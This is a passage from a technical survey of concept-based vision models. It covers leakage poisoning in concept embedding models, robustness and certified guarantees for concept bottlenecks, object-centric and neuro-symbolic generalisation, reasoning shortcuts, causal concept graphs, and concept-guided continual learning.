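Designs such as concept embedding models deliberately let extra information through to make up for missing concepts. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps on familiar data. They tested models with the full list of concepts and with a random subset of about a quarter of the concepts for CUB and a tenth for AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table gives accuracy on the final label.

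| Model | CUB, all concepts | CUB, a quarter | AwA2, all concepts | AwA2, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, no concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Joint CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

The ordinary CBM lost 11 to 15 points when concepts were missing, while the concept embedding model lost at most about two. But the concept embedding model's extra information comes from the image, so a shift can distort it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the resulting damage *leakage poisoning*.

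A concept embedding model mixes two vectors computed from the image, v⁺ and v⁻, according to the concept's predicted probability p. When a user confirms that a concept is present, p becomes 1 and the label predictor receives only v⁺. If the photograph is noisy, v⁺ may be unlike anything the label predictor was trained on, and setting p to 1 doesn't change v⁺. In an ordinary CBM whose concept values are probabilities, the same correction replaces the whole value with 1, so once the user has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same numbers for a noisy photograph as for a clean one.

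The experiments support this explanation. After a simulated expert corrected every concept, the ordinary CBM was equally accurate on clean and noisy images, but the concept embedding model was still much less accurate on the noisy ones. Its concept vectors for clean and noisy images also remained in separate clusters. Interventions had similar problems in other models with extra pathways, including those with residual connections.

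Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for interventions. After an expert corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from those corrected concepts alone. A model that falls short would be more accurate if it ignored the image and used only the corrected concepts.

### How MixCEM limits the extra information

Their own model, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. For "present", the vector is

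v⁺ = a⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺(x)

where a⁺ is learned in training and is the same for every image, and r⁺(x) carries extra information from the image x. The vector for "absent" has the same form. H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. MixCEM keeps 92% of the extra information at p = 0.99, 53% at 0.9, 12% at 0.7, and none at 0.5. This design relies on the tendency of concept predictions to become less certain on unfamiliar images, as they did on noisy CUB photographs. An intervention then changes only how the two vectors mix, so correcting an uncertain concept doesn't restore the distorted information.

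The fixed vectors have to be useful without the extra information, so training minimises the sum of three losses: the loss on the final label, the loss on the concepts, and the label loss when the model uses only the fixed vectors, mixed according to the true concepts. Training also drops the extra part of some vectors at random. After training, a further step adjusts the concept probabilities on separate validation data so that they better reflect how often the predictions are right.

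MixCEM's largest advantage came on AwA2 with a tenth of the concepts. On noisy images, after interventions, it was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate than the concept embedding model and up to about 41 points more accurate than IntCEM, a version of that model trained to make better use of interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report similar advantages with blur, reduced resolution and geometric distortions. MixCEM usually met their minimum standard, but it failed to on CIFAR-10, where CLIP had supplied the concept labels, and at one point on CelebA. They suspect that noisy concept labels caused these failures.

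MixCEM's gains were much smaller without interventions. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced its accuracy from about 75% to 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. So MixCEM made interventions more useful, but its accuracy still depended heavily on them.

It also depends on the predictions becoming uncertain, which noise tends to cause but other shifts may not. If a concept predictor has learned to use water as a cue for webbed feet, it may confidently predict webbed feet for a landbird photographed beside a lake. MixCEM would then keep most of the misleading information. Interventions also require an expert who can still see the concept, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that some shifts may make this impossible.

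### Do concept layers resist small changes?

Researchers also disagree about whether concept layers make a model more robust to small, deliberate changes in its input. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023) found that such changes could alter the predicted concepts, and argued that a concept layer gives an attacker an additional target. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) found that CBMs kept more of their accuracy than end-to-end networks under weak and moderate attacks, especially when the two parts of the CBM were trained sequentially.

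Both findings can be true because the first is about the concepts and the second is about the final label. A change that alters three concepts won't alter the label if the label predictor gives them little weight. The model would then look robust in a test of its labels, even though its explanations had become wrong.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, tried to settle the dispute by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM built on the same network. They used an image generator instead of editing photographs. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a *latent code*, into a picture, so adding noise to the code changes the picture in many ways at once. They also added a concept layer to the generator so they could switch chosen attributes on or off before the picture was generated.

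They kept only generated pictures on which the two models agreed, then measured how often each model's answer changed. On CUB, with 15 concepts, the results included:

| Change to the picture | Standard network changed its answer | CBM changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Latent noise, size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
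| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The CBM's answer changed more often in all nine settings tested. But making nine comparisons increases the likelihood of finding a difference by chance, and after correction for this, only the result for five switched concepts remained statistically significant. Even that result may be weaker than it appears, because the tests compared five random subsets of 200 pictures from the same pool. The subsets could overlap, so they were not fully independent.

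Both models were nearly stable on RIVAL-10, which has ten classes that are easy to tell apart, such as cars and cats. Latent noise changed at most about 0.02% of their answers. Switching ten of the 18 concepts changed 6.2% of the standard network's answers and 6.1% of the CBM's.

When Zhang and colleagues added classes similar to the original ten, the CBM was sometimes more robust than the standard network. With ten such classes added, latent noise at one level changed 6.1% of the CBM's answers and 8.0% of the standard network's. Adding more concepts had no consistent effect. In tests with deliberately chosen changes on CUB, the CBM was more robust to changes in the latent code but less robust to changes in the concepts, which supports part of each side's case.

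### Guarantees against small changes

Random tests can miss the one small change that alters an answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy versions of an input and takes the most common answer. If this answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change smaller than a certain size can alter it. For random noise of size σ in the latent code, that size is

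R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function used earlier for accuracy on the line. If σ is 0.1 and the two answers have probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. In practice, the researchers estimate these probabilities from 1,000 noisy versions and use cautious limits for them, which makes the guarantee smaller.

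On CUB with σ = 0.1, the average guarantee was 0.103 for the standard network and 0.092 for the CBM. Smoothing left the standard network's answer unchanged on 81.7% of pictures, compared with 77.2% for the CBM. On RIVAL-10, the two models' guarantees were identical to four decimal places.

A similar method gives the number of concepts that can be switched with a guarantee that the answer won't change. This number differed far more between datasets than between models. On CUB, it averaged less than 0.01 for both models, so they had almost no guarantee against even one switched concept. On RIVAL-10, with the strongest smoothing, it was about three for both.

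These guarantees apply only to the smoothed models and to pictures the generator can make, so they don't cover an arbitrary change to the pixels of a real photograph, or a new hospital or camera. Zhang and colleagues also kept only pictures on which the models agreed, which excluded cases where one model may already have been wrong. Their results concern post-hoc CBMs, and CBMs trained from the start may behave differently.

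A changed answer can also be correct, because switching five of a bird's 15 attributes may make the picture show another species. The experiment therefore measures how sensitive the models are to these changes, but not how often they are right. In SUB, by contrast, volunteers checked samples of the pictures to confirm that the attribute was there.

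## Do objects, rules and causal graphs generalise further than a list of concepts?

The models described so far turn an image into a list of concept scores, which suits photographs of a single bird. When an image contains several objects, the list doesn't record which concepts belong to which object. A red cube beside a blue sphere gives the same list, "red, blue, cube, sphere", as a blue cube beside a red sphere. Some researchers therefore represent each object separately, combine concepts with explicit rules, or arrange concepts in a causal graph. One hope is that such models will better handle new combinations of familiar parts, which is called *compositional generalisation*.

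### Red cubes, blue spheres and a blue cube

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained only on red cubes and blue spheres, which should then be able to handle blue cubes. This covariate shift, from familiar combinations of properties to new ones, is hard to avoid by collecting more data, because four properties with ten values each make 10,000 kinds of object.

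If the training set contains only red cubes and blue spheres, as in the example, a model can't learn from the pictures alone which words refer to colour and which to shape. A model that used "blue" to mean "round" and "red" to mean "cubic" would answer every training question correctly but call a blue cube red. One correctly labelled red sphere would rule this out. Compositional generalisation therefore needs training data in which the properties vary separately, as well as a model that can recombine them.

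### Questions as programs

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner of Mao and colleagues uses programs to recombine concepts. A vision network finds the objects in an image and computes a vector for each. A language module translates a question about the image into a short program. An executor then runs the program, comparing the object vectors with a learned vector for each concept.

"How many blue cubes are there?" becomes: filter by "blue", filter by "cube", count. With invented scores, and taking the lower score when two filters apply, the calculation might be:

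| Object | "Blue" score | "Cube" score | Score after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Blue sphere | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Blue cube | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The last column adds up to 1.05, so the answer is one. The "filter" and "count" operations are fixed in advance, so they work the same way for combinations that never occurred in training. If the vectors for "blue" and "cube" respond to the right properties, the program will find a blue cube.

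The system learns from images paired with questions and answers, without labelled objects or hand-written programs. It starts with short questions about scenes of up to three objects, such as "What's the color of the cylinder?", and moves on to questions about relations such as "right of". The answers to the early questions name the properties directly, so they give the system almost the same information as concept labels.

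Mao and colleagues' model reached 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, using 10% of the training data. They report that this was 14% better than all the methods they compared it with. After training on small scenes and simple questions, the model also handled larger scenes and more complex questions, where the other methods' accuracy dropped significantly. They then reused the learned concepts to find images that match captions such as "There is a box right of a cylinder", and only the language module needed new training. Other researchers transferred concepts learned from images to a robot and trained only its movements.

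However, CLEVR is a favourable test. It has only a few shapes and colours, and its creators generated the questions from programs much like the ones the system uses. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that many such systems depend on a predefined set of operations and concepts. Newer ones use a large language model to write the program and create a concept for any new word in it. More complex programs are harder to learn from because the training signal must pass back through many unlabelled steps.

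### Separating the properties is not enough

A network without a program might also generalise if it represented colour, shape and size in separate internal variables, which is called a *disentangled* representation. Montero and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training networks to reconstruct pictures of simple shapes, with some combinations of properties left out of the training data. Networks with better-separated variables were no better at reconstructing the missing combinations. Networks that received the true properties as input also failed on the harder combinations.

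Kapl and colleagues found something similar with questions about images. In one of their three sets of generated scenes, based on CLEVRTex, an object's shape, size and material can combine in 192 ways. They kept 20% of the combinations for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of them. As a check, they gave a transformer the true properties of every object instead of an image. It answered nearly every question about familiar combinations correctly. On new combinations, it scored almost 100% after training on 80% of the combinations, but struggled to reach 80% after training on 20%.

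That transformer had, in effect, a perfect concept layer. Its mistakes must have come from the learned part that turned concepts into answers, because nothing in its training ensured that it would handle unseen combinations correctly. This favours fixed operations like those in Mao and colleagues' programs, at least where someone can write them down. Even a perfect concept predictor may not be enough if the label predictor is a flexible network trained on too few combinations.

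### One vector per object

*Object-centric learning* divides a scene into objects without using object labels. The usual method, Slot Attention, starts with a small number of vectors called *slots*. Each patch of the image has a fixed total weight to share among the slots, so more weight for one slot means less for the others. Each slot then moves towards the weighted average of the patches, and the process repeats until, ideally, every object has its own slot. The slots have no human-readable meaning, so the method gives a model structure but no named concepts.

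Theorists have proved that such methods can work under certain conditions. Brady and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can recover the objects if, among other things, each pixel depends on only one of them. Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) extended this to new combinations of objects. In their theory, the model redraws an image from its slots by drawing each one separately and adding up the results:

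image = φ(slot 1) + φ(slot 2) + …

If φ draws each object correctly, it also draws any new group of them correctly. The network that turns images into slots has no such guarantee, so it needs extra training to recover the right slots from images of recombined objects. Real scenes break these conditions when one object hides another or casts a shadow on it. The guarantee also doesn't cover new objects, such as a blue cube, but only new groups of familiar ones.

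Kapl and colleagues tested that harder case. They compared DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, with a version that compresses DINOv2's features into seven slots. DINOv2 describes an image with 256 vectors. A transformer with two or five layers then learned to answer questions from either representation. On new combinations in the CLEVRTex scenes, its accuracy was:

| Question-answering model | Image representation | Trained on 80% of objects | 40% | 20% |
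|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | DINOv2 | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 layers | Slots | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| 5 layers | DINOv2 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| 5 layers | Slots | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |

Slots helped the small model a lot. With the larger model, they hurt when training covered most of the objects and made no difference when it covered few. On the other two sets of scenes, slots gained at most 1.6 points with the small model and 0.4 with the larger one. Kapl and colleagues conclude that object-centric representations are superior in harder settings, but with the larger model, the differences in the hardest setting were only 0.0 to 0.4 points.

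Slots had a clearer advantage in how little computation they needed. On one set of scenes, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best result, and three times as much to finish 3.5 points ahead. Slots also did better with fewer training images. Having fewer vectors doesn't fully explain this, because when a learned layer reduced DINOv2 to seven vectors, the small model scored 8 to 17 points below slots on CLEVRTex. But the slot module also had extra training on images from each dataset, which may explain part of its lead.

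The variety of objects mattered more than the number of images. Nearly all models did at least as well when trained on about 16,000 images from the most varied training set as on 40,000 from the next most varied.

Two studies from 2025 are consistent with this. Mamaghan and colleagues found that large pretrained networks could match object-centric models at answering questions about images, but needed more computation. Rubinstein and colleagues used an existing segmentation model to cut out objects, then encoded each one separately. This beat slot-based methods when backgrounds were misleading, so separating objects was useful there even without learning to do it with slots.

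### Concepts in a causal graph

A standard CBM also treats every concept as a direct influence on the label. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from "smoking" and "cough", although a cough is a symptom of lung cancer, not a cause. The paper's model, C²BM, instead arranges the concepts in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects.

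The model computes a vector from the image for each concept. It predicts the concepts at the top of the graph from their vectors and every other concept from its direct causes:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ Vⱼ

The sum runs over the causes of concept i. A small network computes the weights θᵢⱼ from that concept's vector, so they can differ from one image to the next. If a user corrects a concept, the change passes along the arrows to that concept's effects. De Felice and colleagues found that this improved later predictions with fewer corrections than other models needed.

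To build the graph, a standard algorithm first looks for statistical dependencies among the concepts in the data. These often don't determine the direction of a link. A language model with access to relevant documents then chooses a direction or deletes the link. It answers each query ten times, and the most frequent answer is used.

On Sachs, a known network with 17 links, the algorithm alone made 17 errors, and the language model reduced these to 7. On Hailfinder, a weather network with 66 links, the algorithm made 22 errors with or without the language model. These networks are standard published examples, so the language model may have seen them in training and could do worse on a new problem.

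C²BM was about as accurate as other models on familiar data. To test it under shift, the researchers had the models classify coloured handwritten digits as odd or even. All the odd digits were green in training, but all the even ones were green in the test. Every model failed, including C²BM, because the networks that processed the images had learned to link colour with whether a digit was odd or even.

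The graph helped only after a simulated expert supplied the correct digit. C²BM's accuracy then rose to about 90%, a larger improvement than any other model's. The language model had deleted the link from colour to "odd", so the final step relied on the digit. But someone who knows the digit can tell whether it is odd without a model. The experiment is evidence that a causal graph can keep a shortcut out of the final step, but not that it makes unaided predictions more robust.

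C²BM's weights also let information bypass the concepts. When the researchers removed some concepts from Asia, a small medical network, the accuracy of a CBM with a linear label predictor fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, while C²BM's fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%. The bypass is useful on familiar data but risks leakage poisoning, and De Felice and colleagues themselves warn that C²BM may be less accurate when the image vectors are unlike those seen in training.

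### Right sums from misread digits

Programs and rules are only as good as the concepts they work on. In many neuro-symbolic systems, the training data contain labels for the final answers but not for the concepts, and researchers rely on the rules to give the concepts their intended meaning. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that a system can learn concepts with unintended meanings even when the rules are correct and its answers are perfect. They call this a *reasoning shortcut*.

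Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a fixed rule adds them. The training set contains only 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. If α(0) is the value the network assigns to a picture of a 0, training requires

α(0) + α(1) = 1 and α(0) + α(2) = 2

In the intended solution, the network reads every digit correctly. But a network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1 also gets both sums right, since 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. Shown 1 + 2, it would compute 0 + 1 and answer 1 instead of 3. The digits from 3 to 9 never appear, so training doesn't constrain how the network reads them.

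This differs from leakage because each concept can have a clean, definite value but the wrong meaning. Measuring accuracy on familiar data can't reveal the problem, because the shortcut and the intended solution give the same answers there.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose rule is to stop for pedestrians or red lights. Its network can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still always stop when it should. Suppose engineers put the same network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when there were people in the road. The network's explanations would also be wrong, since it would report a red light when it had seen a pedestrian.

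### When is there only one solution?

Let g be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A network fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training set

The intended solution, α(g) = g, always satisfies this. The concepts are *identified* if no other α satisfies it. Marconato and colleagues' analysis assumes that each image fully reveals its concepts and that the concepts fully determine the answer. The number of solutions then depends on the rule, the combinations in the training set, the training objective and the network's design.

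Digit sums are enough to teach a network to read individual digits correctly if the same network reads each digit separately and the training set includes every pair. Since digits can't be negative, the network can only get 0 + 0 = 0 right by reading 0 correctly. It then has to read 7 correctly to get 0 + 7 = 7, and the same applies to the other digits. If one network reads both digits together, it can misread 3 + 1 as 1 + 3 or 2 + 2 and still get the sum right.

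Marconato and colleagues confirmed this with three neuro-symbolic methods: DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. They trained each on every pair of digits and kept only models that fitted the data almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of the models that read the digits together had learned a shortcut, compared with none of those that read them separately.

Some rules stay ambiguous even with complete data. Suppose the label records whether an odd number of three bits are 1. Reordering the bits or inverting any two of them never changes the label. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of tasks and tools. It includes a program that counts, before any training, the ways a model could interpret the inputs and still get every training label right. For this rule there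 are 24, because the bits can be ordered in six ways and an even number of them can be inverted in four. If the label instead records whether all three bits are 1, only the six reorderings remain. With a single training example, the count for the odd-number rule rises to 192.

### What the remedies cost

Another task that uses the same concepts can rule out a shortcut. In the example with 0, 1 and 2, the wrong reading turns 0 × 2 = 0 into 1 × 1 = 1, so a multiplication task would expose it. When Marconato and colleagues trained all three methods on sums alone, the F1 score for concepts (100% when every concept is right) was close to zero. Training on sums and products of a few digit pairs together raised it to between 98% and 100%. However, someone has to find or design the second task and collect data for it.

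They tested other remedies on a harder problem, where the training set had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The network read the digits separately, but this no longer prevented shortcuts. *Concept labels* here means that some examples came with the true digits. The *entropy penalty* encourages a network to use all ten digits equally often, and *reconstruction* requires it to be able to redraw the image. The F1 scores for concepts were:

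| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Concept labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Concept labels and entropy penalty | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three remedies | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

Without any remedy, the scores for the sums were between 85% and 99%, so a developer who checked only the answers might not have noticed a problem. No single remedy was sufficient, and the best combination depended on the method. Labelling every concept in every example would rule out all but the intended solution, but learning from rules was supposed to avoid that expense.

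Labelling a few well-chosen examples may take less work. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each input with stored examples of the concepts, called prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts rose from 4% to 96% on a similar task with even and odd digits, and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes. The theory behind the method assumes that examples of the same concept form clusters in the network's features, which is more likely to hold for digits and simple shapes than for street scenes.

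Marconato and colleagues had less success on real driving images. DeepProbLog scored 71.4% for actions such as stopping and turning, but only 39.4% for the 21 concepts behind them. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%. Some of the labels were poor, particularly those needed for left turns.

### New rules for the road

rsbench includes generated traffic scenes in which researchers can change the rules, as in the ambulance example. Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model under ordinary traffic rules and then tested them with an exception for emergencies. The CBM had concept labels for about 700 examples, and the others had none. F1 scores were:

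| Model | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80% | 49% | 62% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82% | 46% | 72% |
| CBM | 60% | 61% | 45% |
| Standard network | 93% | 44% | 47% |
| CLIP-based network | 90% | 43% | 81% |

The two rule-based systems lost 18 and 10 points, while the standard network lost 46. Explicit rules should help most with this kind of shift, because an engineer can replace the old rules with the new ones. However, the network built on CLIP's features lost only 9 points and had the highest score under the new rules, although it contains no traffic rules. It could hardly have done so well if the emergency exception had changed most of the answers, so the test probably also measures how well each model recognises what is in unfamiliar scenes.

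The CBM predicted the concepts best but had the lowest action score both before and after the change. Bortolotti and colleagues blame its final linear layer, which they consider too simple to learn the traffic rules. The rule-based systems had the correct rules but got many of the concepts wrong. None of the five models combined accurate concepts with the correct rules, so the experiment can't show how far such a combination would generalise.

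## Why do networks forget, and do concepts help them keep learning?

In the traffic experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues changed the rules but kept the trained networks unchanged. Often, though, a network has to learn to recognize something new, such as another species or disease, and further training can erase what it learned before. Concept-based training has reduced this catastrophic forgetting in recent experiments, but the concepts can lose their meaning while accuracy barely changes.

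### One weight and two tasks

A network uses many of the same weights for every task, so a change that helps with a new task can hurt an old one. Suppose a network has a single weight θ, with a loss of (θ − 1)² on the old task and (θ + 1)² on the new one. After training on the old task, θ is 1, so the old loss is 0 and the new loss is 4. Training on the new task alone then moves θ to −1, which reduces the new loss to 0 but raises the old loss to 4.

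*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task. Training minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the old loss rises when that weight moves. In the example, F is 2, so with λ = 1 the penalty is exactly (θ − 1)². It pulls θ back as hard as the new task pulls it away, which leaves θ at 0 and both losses at 1. With λ = 3, θ settles at 0.5, where the old loss is 0.25 and the new loss is 2.25. No value of λ can bring both losses to zero.

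EWC helps more when the network has spare weights. Suppose the network also has a weight φ that the old task doesn't use, and the new loss is (θ + φ + 1)². Starting from θ = 1 and φ = 0, ordinary training moves both weights down by 1, and the old loss rises to 1. The F for φ is zero, so EWC lets φ move freely, and training reaches θ = 1 and φ = −2, where both losses are 0.

Engineers can also freeze the old weights and add a new module for each task, which amounts to training φ while holding θ at 1, but the network then grows with every task.

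A third approach, *replay*, mixes old examples into the new training data. Storing old examples takes memory and may be unacceptable for private data such as medical records, so some researchers generate artificial ones instead. *Generative Continual Concept Learning* (Rostami, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) fits a probability distribution to a network's internal representations of old classes, then draws samples from it and decodes them into artificial examples. The paper's "concepts" are whole classes, such as the digit 4, rather than named properties of a class.

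A network can also lose its ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two ImageNet classes apart. They measured accuracy only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks didn't affect the results. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. Regularly resetting a small number of little-used units kept the networks able to learn.

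### Adding classes one batch at a time

Most of the experiments with concepts use *class-incremental learning*, in which the training data arrive in phases and each phase brings new classes. At test time, one model has to choose among all the classes seen so far, without being told which phase an image belongs to. According to *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026), this is widely regarded as the hardest form of continual learning.

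Researchers usually report the final accuracy over all classes and a forgetting score. The forgetting score is the average drop, across earlier phases, from the model's best accuracy on a phase's classes to its final accuracy on them. Some of the drop occurs because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among 50, not because the model has forgotten anything. Javadi and colleagues trained their model in ten phases on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its forgetting score was 13.0 points without the old training data, and still 8.7 when it kept all of that data.

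EWC does poorly in this setting. In one comparison on CUB, a small image network trained with EWC reached 55.2% final accuracy, with a forgetting score of 22.3 points. Plain replay with 1,000 stored images reached 64.3% accuracy, with a forgetting score of 14.3 points. Training on all the species at once gave 83.0% accuracy.

### Forgetting in large models

Large pretrained models still forget. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small number of added weights. Their method taught the model as much, but the score fell by only 11%. They gave the model a large bank of memory slots, and it used only a few for each input. They then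 updated only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. This design is modular but has no human-readable concepts.

How much a network forgets also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy given answers, with reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. When the two models did equally well on the new task, the one trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less. Forgetting depended on how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's.

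*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies this finding to cases with no reward to train on. The model is shown a worked example and teaches a copy of itself that doesn't see it. The researchers report that one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

### How saved explanations can preserve a mistake

A network can stay accurate on old classes while the cues it uses to recognise them change, a problem called explanation drift. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this with *Remembering for the Right Reasons* (RRR). RRR stores a saliency map with each replayed image and penalises the network if its map for that image changes later.

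The saved map records which parts of the image the network used, even if they were the wrong ones. Suppose that when a bird photograph enters the memory, the network puts 70% of its relevance on foliage and 30% on the beak. Later training on other birds might reduce the share on foliage to 40%. RRR would penalise this improvement as drift and push the share back towards 70%.

*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (October 2026) makes this argument. It is by Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, who also developed the concept-guided fine-tuning described earlier. Their remedy, C³L (Concept-Consistent Continual Learning), takes its targets from outside the network. As in the fine-tuning method, GPT-4o-mini lists visible attributes for each class, and a segmentation model, here SAM 3, marks them in each stored image. The resulting mask stays fixed as the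 network changes.

Training minimises

L_task + λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_stab

L_task is the ordinary classification loss on new and replayed images. The other two terms apply only to the replayed images and use a relevance map S, again scaled from 0 to 1. L_concept in effect sums −log S over the pixels in the mask, so a concept pixel with a relevance of 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss and one with 0.9 adds 0.11.

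L_stab applies to the background, meaning everything outside the mask:

L_stab = 1 − cos(S_now, S_saved)

The cosine compares the pattern of relevance and ignores its overall strength. If two background pixels had relevances of 0.4 and 0.2 when the image was stored, halving both adds no penalty, while swapping them adds a penalty of 0.2. The saved background map comes from the network itself, so C³L doesn't fully solve the problem it was designed for. The researchers acknowledge that a misleading background cue already present when an image is stored will weaken but not disappear.

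They expect it to weaken because the unscaled relevance values add up to roughly the network's score for the class. If the concepts account for a share ρ of that score, the background accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ. On birds from the first of ten phases, the concepts' share rose from 0.52 to 0.72 during training, and the background's fell from 0.46 to 0.28. The loss rewards a rise in the concepts' share, so one would expect this result, and the researchers did not track the same shares in a network trained without that loss.

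### What C³L achieves

The table gives the final accuracy of a vision transformer after ten phases, with the forgetting score in brackets. The three continual methods each stored 1,000 images. The RRR version uses the same kind of relevance map as C³L. MOS, a recent method, adds small trainable modules to a pretrained network.

| Method | CUB | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
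| RRR | 78.1% (4.2) | 79.5% (3.4) | 63.0% (4.2) | 71.6% (3.3) |
| MOS with replay | 78.8% (3.8) | 80.9% (2.4) | 67.8% (2.2) | 73.6% (2.5) |
| C³L | 83.7% (2.9) | 82.7% (1.9) | 71.1% (1.5) | 76.8% (1.9) |
| All classes at once | 86.1% | 84.6% | 75.3% | 79.0% |

C³L forgot less than the other methods and came within about two to four points of a model trained on everything at once. The gains were larger for a small convolutional network, whose forgetting score on CUB was 5.3 points with C³L and 8.4 with the best competing method.

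C³L also did better when the training data contained a planted shortcut. In one test, the researchers added noise mainly to the images of one class, so the noise became a cue for that class. C³L scored 64.2%, compared with 51.4% for a method designed to remove such biases and 31.5% for RRR.

The ImageNet-A and ObjectNet columns are not measures of robustness, because the networks trained on images from those datasets. For a test of robustness, the researchers took networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them once on 2,500 ImageNet images and then tested them on the two harder datasets:

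| Network and test | Before | After RRR | After C³L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ImageNet-A | 8.6% | 7.9% | 20.2% |
| Small convolutional network, ObjectNet | 21.9% | 21.6% | 36.9% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-A | 13.5% | 13.2% | 30.8% |
| Vision transformer, ObjectNet | 33.9% | 34.5% | 58.0% |

These are large gains, but this test has only one round of training, so it doesn't measure forgetting. It also includes no comparison with masks of the whole object, which produced most of the improvement in the same researchers' earlier work. The earlier results are also hard to reconcile with C³L's, because removing the penalty on background relevance lowered the ImageNet-A score by seven points, yet C³L has no such penalty and gains more.

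### Concepts or outside help?

C³L uses GPT-4o-mini and SAM 3 but the competing methods don't, so its lead might come largely from these models rather than from concepts. Several experiments provide evidence on this.

When the researchers removed the concept loss, final accuracy fell from 83.7% to 73.7% on CUB and from 82.7% to 77.1% on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings. They also had SAM 3 outline the whole object instead of its named parts. On ImageNet-R, accuracy averaged over all phases was 78.1% without the concept loss, 81.1% with object masks and 83.9% with concept masks. Information about the object's location therefore accounted for about half of the gain, and the named parts for the rest. This is better evidence for concepts than the earlier fine-tuning study gave.

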